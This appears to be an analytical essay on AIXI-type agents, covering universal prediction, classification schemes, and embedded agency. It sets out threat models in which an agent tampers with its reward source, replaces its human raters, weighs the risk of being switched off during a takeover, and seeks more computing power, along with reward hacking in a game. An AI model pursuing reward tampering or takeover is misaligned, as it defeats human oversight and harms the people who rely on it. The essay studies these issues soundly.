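The test is strong evidence against mixtures that give the counting rule a weight of 0.1 or more. It is weaker evidence against mixtures in general, because a universal mixture might give that rule much less weight. Over 256 symbols, the three best models levelled off at 7 to 13 bits behind the rule, as a mixture would if it gave the rule a weight between 1/128 and 1/8,192. Other models kept falling further behind, which is harder to reconcile with any mixture, although they might have levelled off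 in a longer test.

Zenil and colleagues also found that the models gave some probability to continuations that none of the 177,591 programs ever produces. Solomonoff's predictor would do this too, since it also considers every other program. The largest model they tested had 35 billion parameters (adjustable weights), a fifth as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. Zenil and colleagues exclude newer systems such as Fable and Astra from their conclusion because they believe these systems build explicit symbolic models in addition to predicting text.

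#### Adding a planner

AIXI's architecture has two halves, averaging and planning. *From AGI to ASI* leaves open how closely the planning software that developers build around language models matches AIXI's design, and whether reinforcement training teaches a model to plan internally.

*Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) works out what would follow if a learned model came close to an ideal mixture and an agent then planned with it. The gap between the model and the mixture, η, is the number of extra bits the model loses over an average training episode. But a planner chooses which situations its model will face next, and it tends to choose those where the model overestimates the reward. Even a perfect training score guarantees nothing about situations that never came up in training. For example, if a model learned the stay-or-try game only from agents that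 stayed, it could make any prediction about trying without affecting its training score.

Suwandi proves a limit on the damage. Call a situation poorly covered if the agent's plan would reach it more than *c* times as often as training did. With total reward on a scale from 0 to 1, the error in the model's estimate of a plan's value is at most

$$\text{(chance of entering a poorly covered situation)} + \sqrt{\tfrac{\ln 2}{2}\, c\, \eta}$$

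If η is 0.001 bits, *c* is 10 and the chance is 2%, the error is at most about 0.08. In the reversible version of the stay-or-try example, trying was worth only 0.03 more than staying, so an agent that met these conditions could still make the opposite choice from AIXI.

Errors in particular environments can be much larger. Li and Teng showed that rare environments can multiply a predictor's error, and Suwandi shows that rare actions can multiply it again. If an environment has a 10-bit program and the agent's actions were a hundred times rarer in training than in use, the error can grow by a factor on the order of 2¹⁰ × 100, or about 100,000. But if nothing the agent has seen before a prediction distinguishes the rare environment from the others, only the rarity of the actions matters for that prediction.

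These results are the kind of prediction that makes a class useful, and they hold for any network that meets the conditions. But checking whether a network meets them requires comparing its loss with the ideal mixture's, which is possible for context trees but not for the universal prior. Suwandi notes that the papers linking language models to universal prediction don't show that any deployed model meets the condition, and that a good score on unrelated text wouldn't show this either.

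Another problem is that records of human behaviour often leave out things that people knew. Suppose the records of the stay-or-try game come from people who knew which environment they were in, and so tried only in the good one. A model trained on these records would learn that trying always succeeds. For an agent without that knowledge, trying would succeed one time in nine under the second machine's weights. Suwandi's results require that the people in the records had no such hidden information, which is a strong assumption for text from the internet.

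People might count as AIXI-type by architecture. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* suggests that Self-AIXI arguably describes human planning, since people make plans without knowing which strategy they will eventually follow. But Self-AIXI replaces most of AIXI's planning with predictions of its own behaviour, so a person who resembled it would be less like AIXI in architecture than MC-AIXI-CTW is.

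### By assumptions

Every program runs on a physical machine, so no real agent is separate from its environment. For "AIXI-type" in this sense to describe any real algorithm, the assumption of separation has to be about how the algorithm represents its situation. An algorithm qualifies if its hypotheses allow the environment to affect it only through percepts, and if it tries to maximise a reward included in those percepts.

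AIXI*tl*, MC-AIXI-CTW, Q-learners and MuZero all fit this description. A Gödel machine doesn't, since its proofs concern its own code and hardware. *From AGI to ASI* lists the Gödel machine among the alternative theories motivated by AIXI's limitations. The knowledge-seeking agent is separate from its environment but doesn't seek reward, so it fits only half of the description. A pretrained language model predicts text and receives no reward.

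Language-model agents are a disputed case because of how reinforcement training works. A separate program scores the network's outputs and adjusts its weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The network may never receive the score as an input, and after training there may be no score. The training procedure therefore fits the assumption about reward fairly well, but the finished agent might be pursuing something other than reward. If AIXI's proper counterpart is a learning procedure, a theorem about how AIXI pursues reward applies most directly to the training procedure, and applying it to the finished agent requires a further argument.

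Whether people count as AIXI-type is disputed for a similar reason. As Legg and Hutter conceded, pain and pleasure arise inside a person, so a human fits the class only if part of the brain counts as environment.

Apart from these cases, one can usually tell whether an algorithm belongs to the class from its objective and the form of its hypotheses. Membership also supports predictions, because several proofs about AIXI's failures use only the assumptions that define the class. But Q-learners share those assumptions, even though they have no universal prior and don't plan. A prediction that also covers Q-learners doesn't depend on anything distinctive about AIXI, so "reward maximiser with a fixed boundary" would be a more accurate name for the class.

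A participant in the discussion of *Failures of an embodied AIXI* described the claim that general AI "is not reduced to building better and better approximations of AIXI" as fairly weak and obvious. If AIXI's assumptions are what matter, the claim is right, because a closer approximation would also reproduce them more faithfully.

### Other ways to divide the field

Reinforcement learning already has a standard division between model-based and model-free algorithms. AIXI, MC-AIXI-CTW and MuZero are model-based, while Q-learners and AIQI are model-free. Kim and Lee point out that before AIQI, all the established optimal agents for general environments were model-based, while practical reinforcement learning is mostly model-free. A few algorithms are hard to classify. Compress and Control (2015), for example, predicts total reward much as AIQI does, but uses a model to do so.

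The division between model-based and model-free agents supports some predictions. If the reward changes and the environment doesn't, an agent with a model can work out a new plan from what it already knows, whereas a Q-learner's estimates are tied to the old reward. But the division doesn't explain every difference between AIQI and AIXI. In the red button example, AIQI learned the wrong lesson from a clumsy player's record because it measures what the player's own behaviour earned. A Q-learner is also model-free, but one that remembered its last two presses could learn the right lesson from the same record, since it values each press by the best action that could follow.

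In *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, Bennett divides approaches to AI by what they maximise. "Scale-maxing" means using more computing power, data and parameters, and it produced today's language models. "Simp-maxing" means preferring the simplest model, and Bennett puts AIXI in this group, along with common techniques that stop networks from fitting their data too closely. "W-maxing", Bennett's own approach, means preferring the weakest policy that fits.

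Bennett describes scale-maxing, simp-maxing and w-maxing as guiding principles, not algorithms, and they overlap. Developers of large networks often also use one of the simplifying techniques, which makes the system both scale-maxed and simp-maxed. Bennett also says w-maxing and simp-maxing can happen together. An approach can therefore belong to two groups or all three, and it may be unclear which principle explains its success.

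The division does suggest experiments, though. In tests on binary arithmetic, Bennett reports that w-maxing improved the rate of generalisation by 110% to 500% over simp-maxing. If that held for larger problems, knowing which principle an algorithm follows would help predict how well it handles new cases. But binary arithmetic is a very small domain, and the tests compared two ways of choosing a single hypothesis. AIXI doesn't choose one, so the result doesn't directly apply to it.

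Bennett also divides the tools of AI into search, which constructs a solution within given rules, and approximation, which adjusts a model until it roughly fits the data. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players, used search to explore sequences of moves and approximation, in the form of neural networks, to estimate how likely each sequence was to win. Bennett observes that one can in theory frame any problem as search. A class of "search algorithms" defined that loosely would be as uninformative as an "AIXI-type" class that includes all work on general AI because all of it approximates AIXI.

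The table compares the main divisions. It splits the architectural meaning in two, because the tests give different results for a mixture that somebody wrote down and one that a network may have learned.

| Division | Are some agents outside? | Can one decide? | Does it support new predictions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Only with a minimum score | No | Hardly any |
| Limit | Yes | When there is a proof | Only about the distant future |
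| Architecture, explicit mixture | Yes | Yes, apart from how broad is broad enough | Yes |
| Architecture, learned mixture | Yes | Only when the ideal mixture is known | Yes, if the conditions hold |
| Assumptions | Yes | Usually | Yes, but also for agents unlike AIXI |
| Model-based or model-free | Yes | Usually | Some |
| Scale, simplicity or weakness | The groups overlap | Often unclear | Possibly |

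The explicit mixture comes closest to passing all three tests. If the designers wrote down the hypotheses and their weights, we can predict how much worse the agent's predictions can be than those of any hypothesis on the list, and that the agent will never adopt a hypothesis that isn't on it. Both predictions would also hold for an agent with only twenty hypotheses. Researchers already call such agents Bayesian, and "AIXI-type" adds only that the list is very long.

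## Which conclusions about AIXI hold for agents inside the world

Hutter's equation defines AIXI as separate from the world it acts in, but a real agent runs on hardware that is part of the world and can be heated, copied or broken. Many well-known arguments about AIXI concern what would happen if someone built it anyway. Whether they apply to physical agents depends on which of AIXI's assumptions they rely on.

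### Why AIXI cannot represent itself

*Embedded Agency* compares AIXI to Alexei, a man playing a video game. Alexei sees only the screen and acts only through the controller, and he is smart enough to hold in his head every game he might be playing. He may not know which one he is playing, but he never has to think about his own brain.

AIXI can't model its own computation, partly because it is uncomputable while all its hypotheses are computable. AIXI*tl* is computable but has a similar problem. It limits the running time of each program it considers, but it runs so many of them that its own running time exceeds the limit, so it is not among the programs it considers.

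Even if AIXI were computable, the way its actions enter the equation would still be a problem. Hutter gives each program the actions as input, so a program has to produce the percepts that follow from the actions but doesn't have to model where the actions come from.

In a long online argument about this point, one participant observed that some of AIXI's programs simulate a robot in a room with a camera and a mirror, and that experience would shift weight towards the accurate programs. The participant asked why AIXI couldn't then learn that it was the robot. Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, granted that AIXI*tl* might learn that the contents of the robot's memory matched its own calculations. But he argued that it would still plan as if its future choices didn't depend on that memory, and wouldn't pay a penny to stop a cosmic ray from corrupting it.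 The simulated robot's next action comes from outside the simulation, however detailed the robot is.

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, argued instead that AIXI would learn enough physics to attribute its actions to a computer, decide that its own choices had no effect, and behave erratically. Wyeth replies that AIXI's models are given its actions as input, so an explanation in which the robot follows that input is always simpler than one that derives the same actions from physics. This reply works as long as the robot does what AIXI chooses.

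### Taking over the reward

AIXI maximises the reward in its percepts, and in a physical machine something has to produce that reward. Daniel Dewey argued in 2011 that AIXI-like agents would find and modify whatever produced it. If people gave the rewards, for example, the agent would try to replace those people with a more reliable mechanism. *Delusion Box* notes that Yudkowsky had made a similar argument earlier. Michael Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne make the claim about advanced agents in general in the title of their 2022 paper, *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*.

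Suppose a cleaning robot gets its reward from a sensor that judges how clean the floor is. Everything the robot has seen fits both the hypothesis that reward depends on the state of the floor and the hypothesis that it depends on the sensor's reading. The robot could find out which is right by holding a picture of a clean floor in front of the sensor. AIXI would run this test if the information seemed worth the reward lost by running it.

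Once AIXI knows that the reward follows the sensor, its decision depends on how difficult the takeover is. Suppose the takeover requires ten turns without reward, followed by the maximum reward of 1 on every turn. With a discount factor of 0.95, this is worth as much as a steady reward of about 0.60 a turn, so a robot that earns 0.7 by cleaning will keep cleaning. With a factor of 0.99, the takeover is worth about 0.90, so the robot will attempt it. If there were also a one-in-four chance that someone would switch it off for good during the attempt, the value would fall to 0.68 and cleaning would be better again. The argument shows that AIXI has a reason to attempt the takeover, but whether it does so depends on its circumstances.

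This argument assumes only that the agent maximises perceived reward and can influence the source of that reward. It does not require AIXI to represent its own hardware, so the conclusion should also hold for an agent inside the world. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) examines such a case. Its agents closely resemble AIXI, but each can use a "delusion box" to change its own inputs, and the environment can read and rewrite the agent's code.

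Under reasonable conditions, Ring and Orseau's reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only task is to survive, because once it uses the box to fake the maximum reward, only damage to its code can reduce that reward. They also studied agents that pursue a goal, accurate prediction or knowledge. Only the knowledge-seeking agent behaved entirely as expected, because faked inputs tell it nothing new about the world.

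Changing the goal makes the conclusion easier to avoid. In 2012 Hibbard proposed a utility function defined on the agent's model of the world instead of on its inputs. A robot with such a goal would want a clean floor, so putting a picture of one in front of its sensor wouldn't help, provided the robot knew it was a picture. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* accepts that the agent needs an accurate model, but argues that an agent without one would fail in much simpler ways, just as someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while trying to dry their hair.

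The argument about reward therefore applies to any embodied agent that plans to maximise its future perceived reward and is capable enough to find and control the source of that reward. Training a network with rewards doesn't necessarily produce such an agent.

Dario Amodei and colleagues argued in 2016 that misleading rewards would also be a problem for much more limited systems. In one boat-racing game, a program learned to collect points by going in circles, and lost the race. The problem there was a badly chosen reward, since the program hadn't tampered with the scoring mechanism.

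### Dropping an anvil on its own computer

Critics of AIXI also argue that a physical version might destroy itself out of curiosity. AIXI can learn that breaking its camera makes the picture go dark, or that a broken arm no longer lifts things, because these are facts about how percepts follow from actions. But it can't represent the possibility that breaking its computer would change how it chooses actions, so it might drop an anvil on the computer to see what happens. In *Anvil Problem*, Fox mentions that the missing self-model could be treated as a detail that a formal abstraction has to leave out, but considers an understanding of self-analysis essential to building a general AI.

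Hutter always insisted to Wyeth that AIXI would not drop the anvil. They disagreed for some time before noticing that they were using different definitions of AIXI. The usual definition, as the policy with the highest expected reward, determines what AIXI does after any history that its own choices could produce. If someone interferes with its computer, the history contains an action AIXI would never have chosen, and the definition doesn't determine what it does next.

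One option is for AIXI to accept the recorded actions and carry on as well as it can. Wyeth compares this to watching a clumsy friend play a video game and then taking over the controller. The friend's bad moves say nothing about the rules of the game. The other option is for AIXI to ignore the record and use its past percepts to recalculate what it would have chosen on each turn. The difference matters if engineers attach a probe that makes the robot's arm go the wrong way:

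| Turn | Probe | AIXI's choice | Movement of the arm | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Right | Right | 1 |
| 2 | On | Right | Left | 0 |
| 3 | Off | Right | Right | 1 |

If AIXI relies on the record, its action on turn 2 was "left", the arm went left and there was no reward, so nothing seems unusual. If it recalculates the action, it gets "right", but the arm went left. AIXI can then learn that the probe takes away its control of the arm.

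Wyeth proves that the recalculating version handles this kind of tampering as well as possible. Let μ be the world, *f* a computable rule for how the tampering changes actions, and μ*_f* the world with the tampering counted as part of it. Then

$$V_\mu^{\,f\circ\pi_{\text{off}}} = V_{\mu_f}^{\,\pi_{\text{AIXI}}}$$

The left side is the expected reward of the recalculating agent when the tampering changes its actions, and the right side is that of an ordinary AIXI playing a game that sometimes changes its moves. AIXI can already handle such a game, because the game is another computable environment.

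Anvils don't appear in the theorem, so Wyeth adds an informal argument about them. Before giving the robot powerful actuators, engineers would teach it about the world and interfere with its computer in small, harmless ways. The robot would learn that physical events inside the computer can take away its control. It could then reasonably infer that an anvil might take away its control permanently and leave it with no further reward.

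This is a good answer to the claim that AIXI can never learn to protect its hardware, but it needs engineers to provide the experience safely, and it assumes that the physical agent approximates AIXI very well. The agent still doesn't understand that its choices depend on its computer. Wyeth suspects that it might not realise this just from learning that computers exist, although he can't think of a case where that would matter in practice.

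The anvil argument holds for AIXI under the usual treatment of unexpected actions, but a fairly small change may be enough to avoid the problem, so we can't conclude that a new theory is needed.

AIXI has a perfect record of its history. *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) instead treats memory as part of the environment, which can alter it, and shows that in some environments only an agent that acts randomly can be optimal. Suppose an environment gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent's action differs from its last one, but resets the agent's memory to the same state on every turn. A deterministic agent always repeats its action and gets no reward, while an agent that flips a coin averages 0.5 per turn. The conclusion that some deterministic policy is always optimal therefore holds for AIXI but not for every physical agent.

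### Bargaining with someone who can read the code

Soares invented a game to show that self-knowledge can matter even when nothing is broken. A robot, Rob, carries cargo worth $1 and meets another robot, Omega, whose cargo is worth $100. Omega will trade only if it can see that Rob is committed to handing over its own cargo. To check, Omega inspects the first eight memory registers of Rob's computer, which must contain a particular short program that drops the cargo and then waits.

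A simple hard-coded program can win this game, but a robot running AIXI*tl* can't, no matter how large the AIXI*tl* is or how many rounds it plays. AIXI*tl* controls only its output register, and Omega looks at the other registers.

In a second game, which doesn't involve reading code, Rob and Omega each get 2 if they cooperate. Rob can get 3 by exploiting Omega, but only after a long calculation to find out how. Omega can measure Rob's temperature and refuses to cooperate if Rob heats up, which leaves each of them with 1. AIXI*tl* runs a vast number of programs on every turn and can't stop, so in Rob's place it always heats up and never gets the 2.

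Wyeth replies that nobody can read AIXI's code, because AIXI is uncomputable and no code implements it. He concedes that Soares mostly avoids this objection by using AIXI*tl*, but he doesn't think AIXI*tl* is a direct approximation of AIXI. Soares claims that AIXI itself would lose the first game in an imaginary universe where an uncomputable machine could run, because it too would control only its output. The argument therefore doesn't depend on AIXI having readable code.

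Wyeth also doubts that such situations are common. The nearest human equivalent he can think of is a doctor who will treat a patient only if a brain scan shows a particular pattern. People can direct their attention but can't control individual neurons, so most would fail this test for most patterns. Wyeth suggests giving an approximation of AIXI similarly limited control by letting it choose which calculations a lower-level program runs, and treating those choices as actions.

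Another participant in the discussion proposed a more specific design in which the robot would save a copy of AIXI*tl*, run whatever program AIXI*tl* had written, and then restore the copy. AIXI*tl* could then fill the registers as Omega demanded. The participant admitted that AIXI*tl* still wouldn't understand that it could die and would have no control over the copy. Soares had warned that the more obvious approach, connecting the output directly to the source code, would produce a program that was no longer AIXI*tl* and might not even have a model of its environment.

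Soares's conclusion holds only in the narrow sense that an agent does badly when others respond to something about it that its actions don't control. This is true of AIXI*tl*, but equally of a chess program that can't edit itself, so it isn't specific to AIXI. The games do show that AIXI*tl*'s guarantee of superiority, which assumes an environment separate from the agent, doesn't hold when the agent's hardware is part of the game.

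### Treating actions like percepts

If AIXI's problem is that its actions come from outside its hypotheses, the obvious fix is to make the hypotheses predict them. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies an agent built this way, called joint AIXI. The agent uses Solomonoff's method to predict a single sequence of alternating actions and percepts, then plans with those predictions. Wyeth and Hutter note that people usually assumed this would fail, but hadn't proved it.

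In their simple test environment, the agent picks 0 or 1 and receives that number as its reward. One of the programs AIXI considers copies the action to the reward, so it fits the rewards whatever the agent does. If that program is 10 bits long, the total weight of the programs that fit the rewards never falls below 1/1,024. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for joint AIXI, some sequence of actions drives the corresponding probability to zero. Their proof relies on an earlier theorem that Solomonoff's predictor can fail to learn that every second bit of a sequence copies the one before.

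The failure is possible because joint AIXI also weights hypotheses by how well they predict its own actions. Suppose two hypotheses predicted the past rewards equally well, but one gave each of the last ten actions a probability of 0.5 and the other gave each of them 0.9. The second would have gained a factor of about 357 over the first, even if it is wrong about the next reward. For some sequences of actions, hypotheses that are wrong about the environment can keep gaining weight in this way.

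Rescaling Solomonoff's probabilities for the next bit so that they add up to 1 removes the problem in many environments. They can add up to less than 1 because some programs stop producing output. If they are 0.6 and 0.2, for example, dividing each by their sum gives 0.75 and 0.25. Wyeth and Hutter show that after this correction, joint AIXI's predictor eventually learns any deterministic computable environment, whatever the actions are, as long as the percepts never stop. It is an open question whether the predictor also learns environments that involve chance, though they think it unlikely.

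The paper confirms one informal criticism, that applying Solomonoff's method to actions and percepts together can fail. This is a worst-case result, because the harmful sequences are uncomputable and chosen to cause the failure, and joint AIXI might never choose such actions itself. Wyeth and Hutter say they don't know whether it would learn to behave well in reasonable environments. Their theorems don't show that an embodied AIXI would drop the anvil, seize its reward or lose to someone who reads its code.

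### Agents that can model each other

AIXI also can't represent another AIXI, and adding the other agent to its hypotheses isn't enough. Suppose Alice and Bob are agents who each have a list of policies the other might follow. If Alice adds Bob's policy to her list, her predictions change, so her best policy may change too. Bob then has to add Alice's new policy, which may change his own, and so on. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains that the solution has to be a class of hypotheses rich enough to include the agents that act optimally using that class.

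Reflective oracles make such a class possible because, unlike an ordinary halting oracle, they can answer questions about programs that consult them. Each question is whether a program will output 1 with probability greater than some number. If the probability is exactly that number, the oracle may answer at random.

The oracle's random answers prevent a contradiction. A program could query the oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with probability greater than one half, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Always answering yes would be wrong, because the program would output 0, and always answering no would be wrong because it would output 1. But if the oracle answers yes half of the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and in that case the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

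Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Christiano proved in 2015 that reflective oracles exist. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) showed that some are limit-computable. An agent like AIXI whose hypotheses are programs with access to such an oracle can consider environments that contain other agents of the same kind, because the agent's best policy can itself be computed with the oracle (*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*). Wyeth and Hutter call this version, reflective AIXI, an "excellent (and perhaps underappreciated)" approach to embeddedness.

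AIXI can therefore model its equals once its hypotheses can consult such an oracle. But this solution is partly arbitrary, because there can be many reflective oracles. If two drivers have to choose a side of the road, one oracle might predict that both will drive on the left and another that both will drive on the right. Both predictions are consistent, and Wyeth notes that no oracle currently stands out as the natural one.

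#### When the other agent is a copy

Reflective AIXI can model other agents like itself, but it still treats its own actions as coming from outside the world it models. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans et al.) combines a hypothesis class that includes the agents using it with joint prediction of actions and percepts. Each hypothesis is a "universe" that generates the agent's behaviour and everything else, so the agent's own actions are evidence about similar agents elsewhere.

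An agent that treats its own choice as evidence about an exact copy's choice will cooperate with that copy in the prisoner's dilemma, where standard game theory recommends defecting. Suppose two players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. Whatever the other player does, defecting gives a player 1 or 2 more points than cooperating, which is why standard game theory recommends it. But exact copies will make the same choice, so the agent expects 3 points if it cooperates and 1 if it defects.

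The agent doesn't need to be certain that the other player is a copy. Suppose it thinks this has probability *s*, and otherwise expects the other player to cooperate half of the time. Cooperating is then worth 3*s* + 1.5(1 − *s*) and defecting is worth *s* + 3(1 − *s*), so cooperating is better whenever *s* is above 3/7, or about 43%.

A preference for simple hypotheses makes universes that contain copies of an agent more plausible. If an agent takes 1,000 bits to describe, two unrelated agents take about 2,000 bits, but two copies of the same agent take only a little over 1,000. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under a universal prior over universes, an agent's policy and its environment always share some information.

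If such agents' hypotheses include the true universe, their behaviour provably approaches a state in which each plays a nearly best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are. Those beliefs may be wrong about actions the agent never takes. The agents must give a nonzero probability to every action they might take, because they can't predict what would follow from an action with a probability of zero.

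Decision theorists have long disagreed about whether it is rational to cooperate with a copy of oneself. Causal decision theorists point out that one player's choice doesn't affect the other's, so defecting gains more whatever the other does. Meulemans and colleagues give two reasons for instead treating a player's choice as evidence of what its copy will do. Doing so opens up new ways to cooperate, and it suits current AI models, which estimate how likely one thing is given another but don't easily predict the effects of an intervention. The first reason describes an attractive result but doesn't show that the reasoning is right. But their work does show that the usual conclusion, that AIXI-like agents would defect against their copies, depends on treating the agent's actions as an outside input.

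Meulemans and colleagues suggest their agents as a theoretical model for AI agents built on large pretrained networks, which also predict actions and observations together. But they note that developers mostly use the pretrained network as a starting point and then train it on what worked in the past, whereas the agents in the theory use their predictions to plan for a future that may be different.

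### Self-improvement

Soares's more general objection is that AIXI assumes it will always be AIXI. He argues that an agent that rapidly makes itself more intelligent has to acquire computing resources and redesign itself while keeping its goals stable, and AIXI's equation can't describe any of this. Wyeth concedes this, so there is no theorem about AIXI's self-improvement to transfer to physical agents. The lack of a theorem isn't evidence that physical agents can't or won't improve themselves.

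The embedded versions of AIXI don't yet settle which conclusions hold for agents inside the world. Reflective AIXI still has unlimited computing power, which Wyeth and Hutter consider a serious limitation because it leaves unclear how such an agent would approach self-improvement. Orseau and Ring make a more radical proposal, in which the agent is just a set of bits inside the machine that computes the universe. This includes every way the world could change the agent, but Wyeth and Hutter think the proposal assumes too little to be a useful theory of intelligence.

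The introduction to *From AGI to ASI* bases its discussion of how machines might improve themselves on quantities that do not appear in AIXI's equation, because AIXI has infinite computing power from the start. It estimates that each year hardware performance per dollar grows by a factor of 1.5, spending on hardware by a factor of 2.5 and the efficiency of algorithms by a factor of 3. Together, these multiply effective computing power by about 11 a year, which the paper rounds down to 10. If AI systems also speed up AI research, the growth rate itself could rise, although the paper expects practical obstacles to slow it eventually.

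Wyeth has found one way an approximation of AIXI might come to seek more computing power without representing itself. Suppose the recalculating agent from the anvil problem gets a faster computer. When it recalculates what it should have done in the past, it may get better answers than it did at the time. Its old mistakes would then look like tampering, and it might learn that this apparent tampering becomes rarer when the computer it runs on has more processors. Wyeth hasn't been able to prove that this would happen, because an approximation's choices may change erratically as it gets more time to compute.
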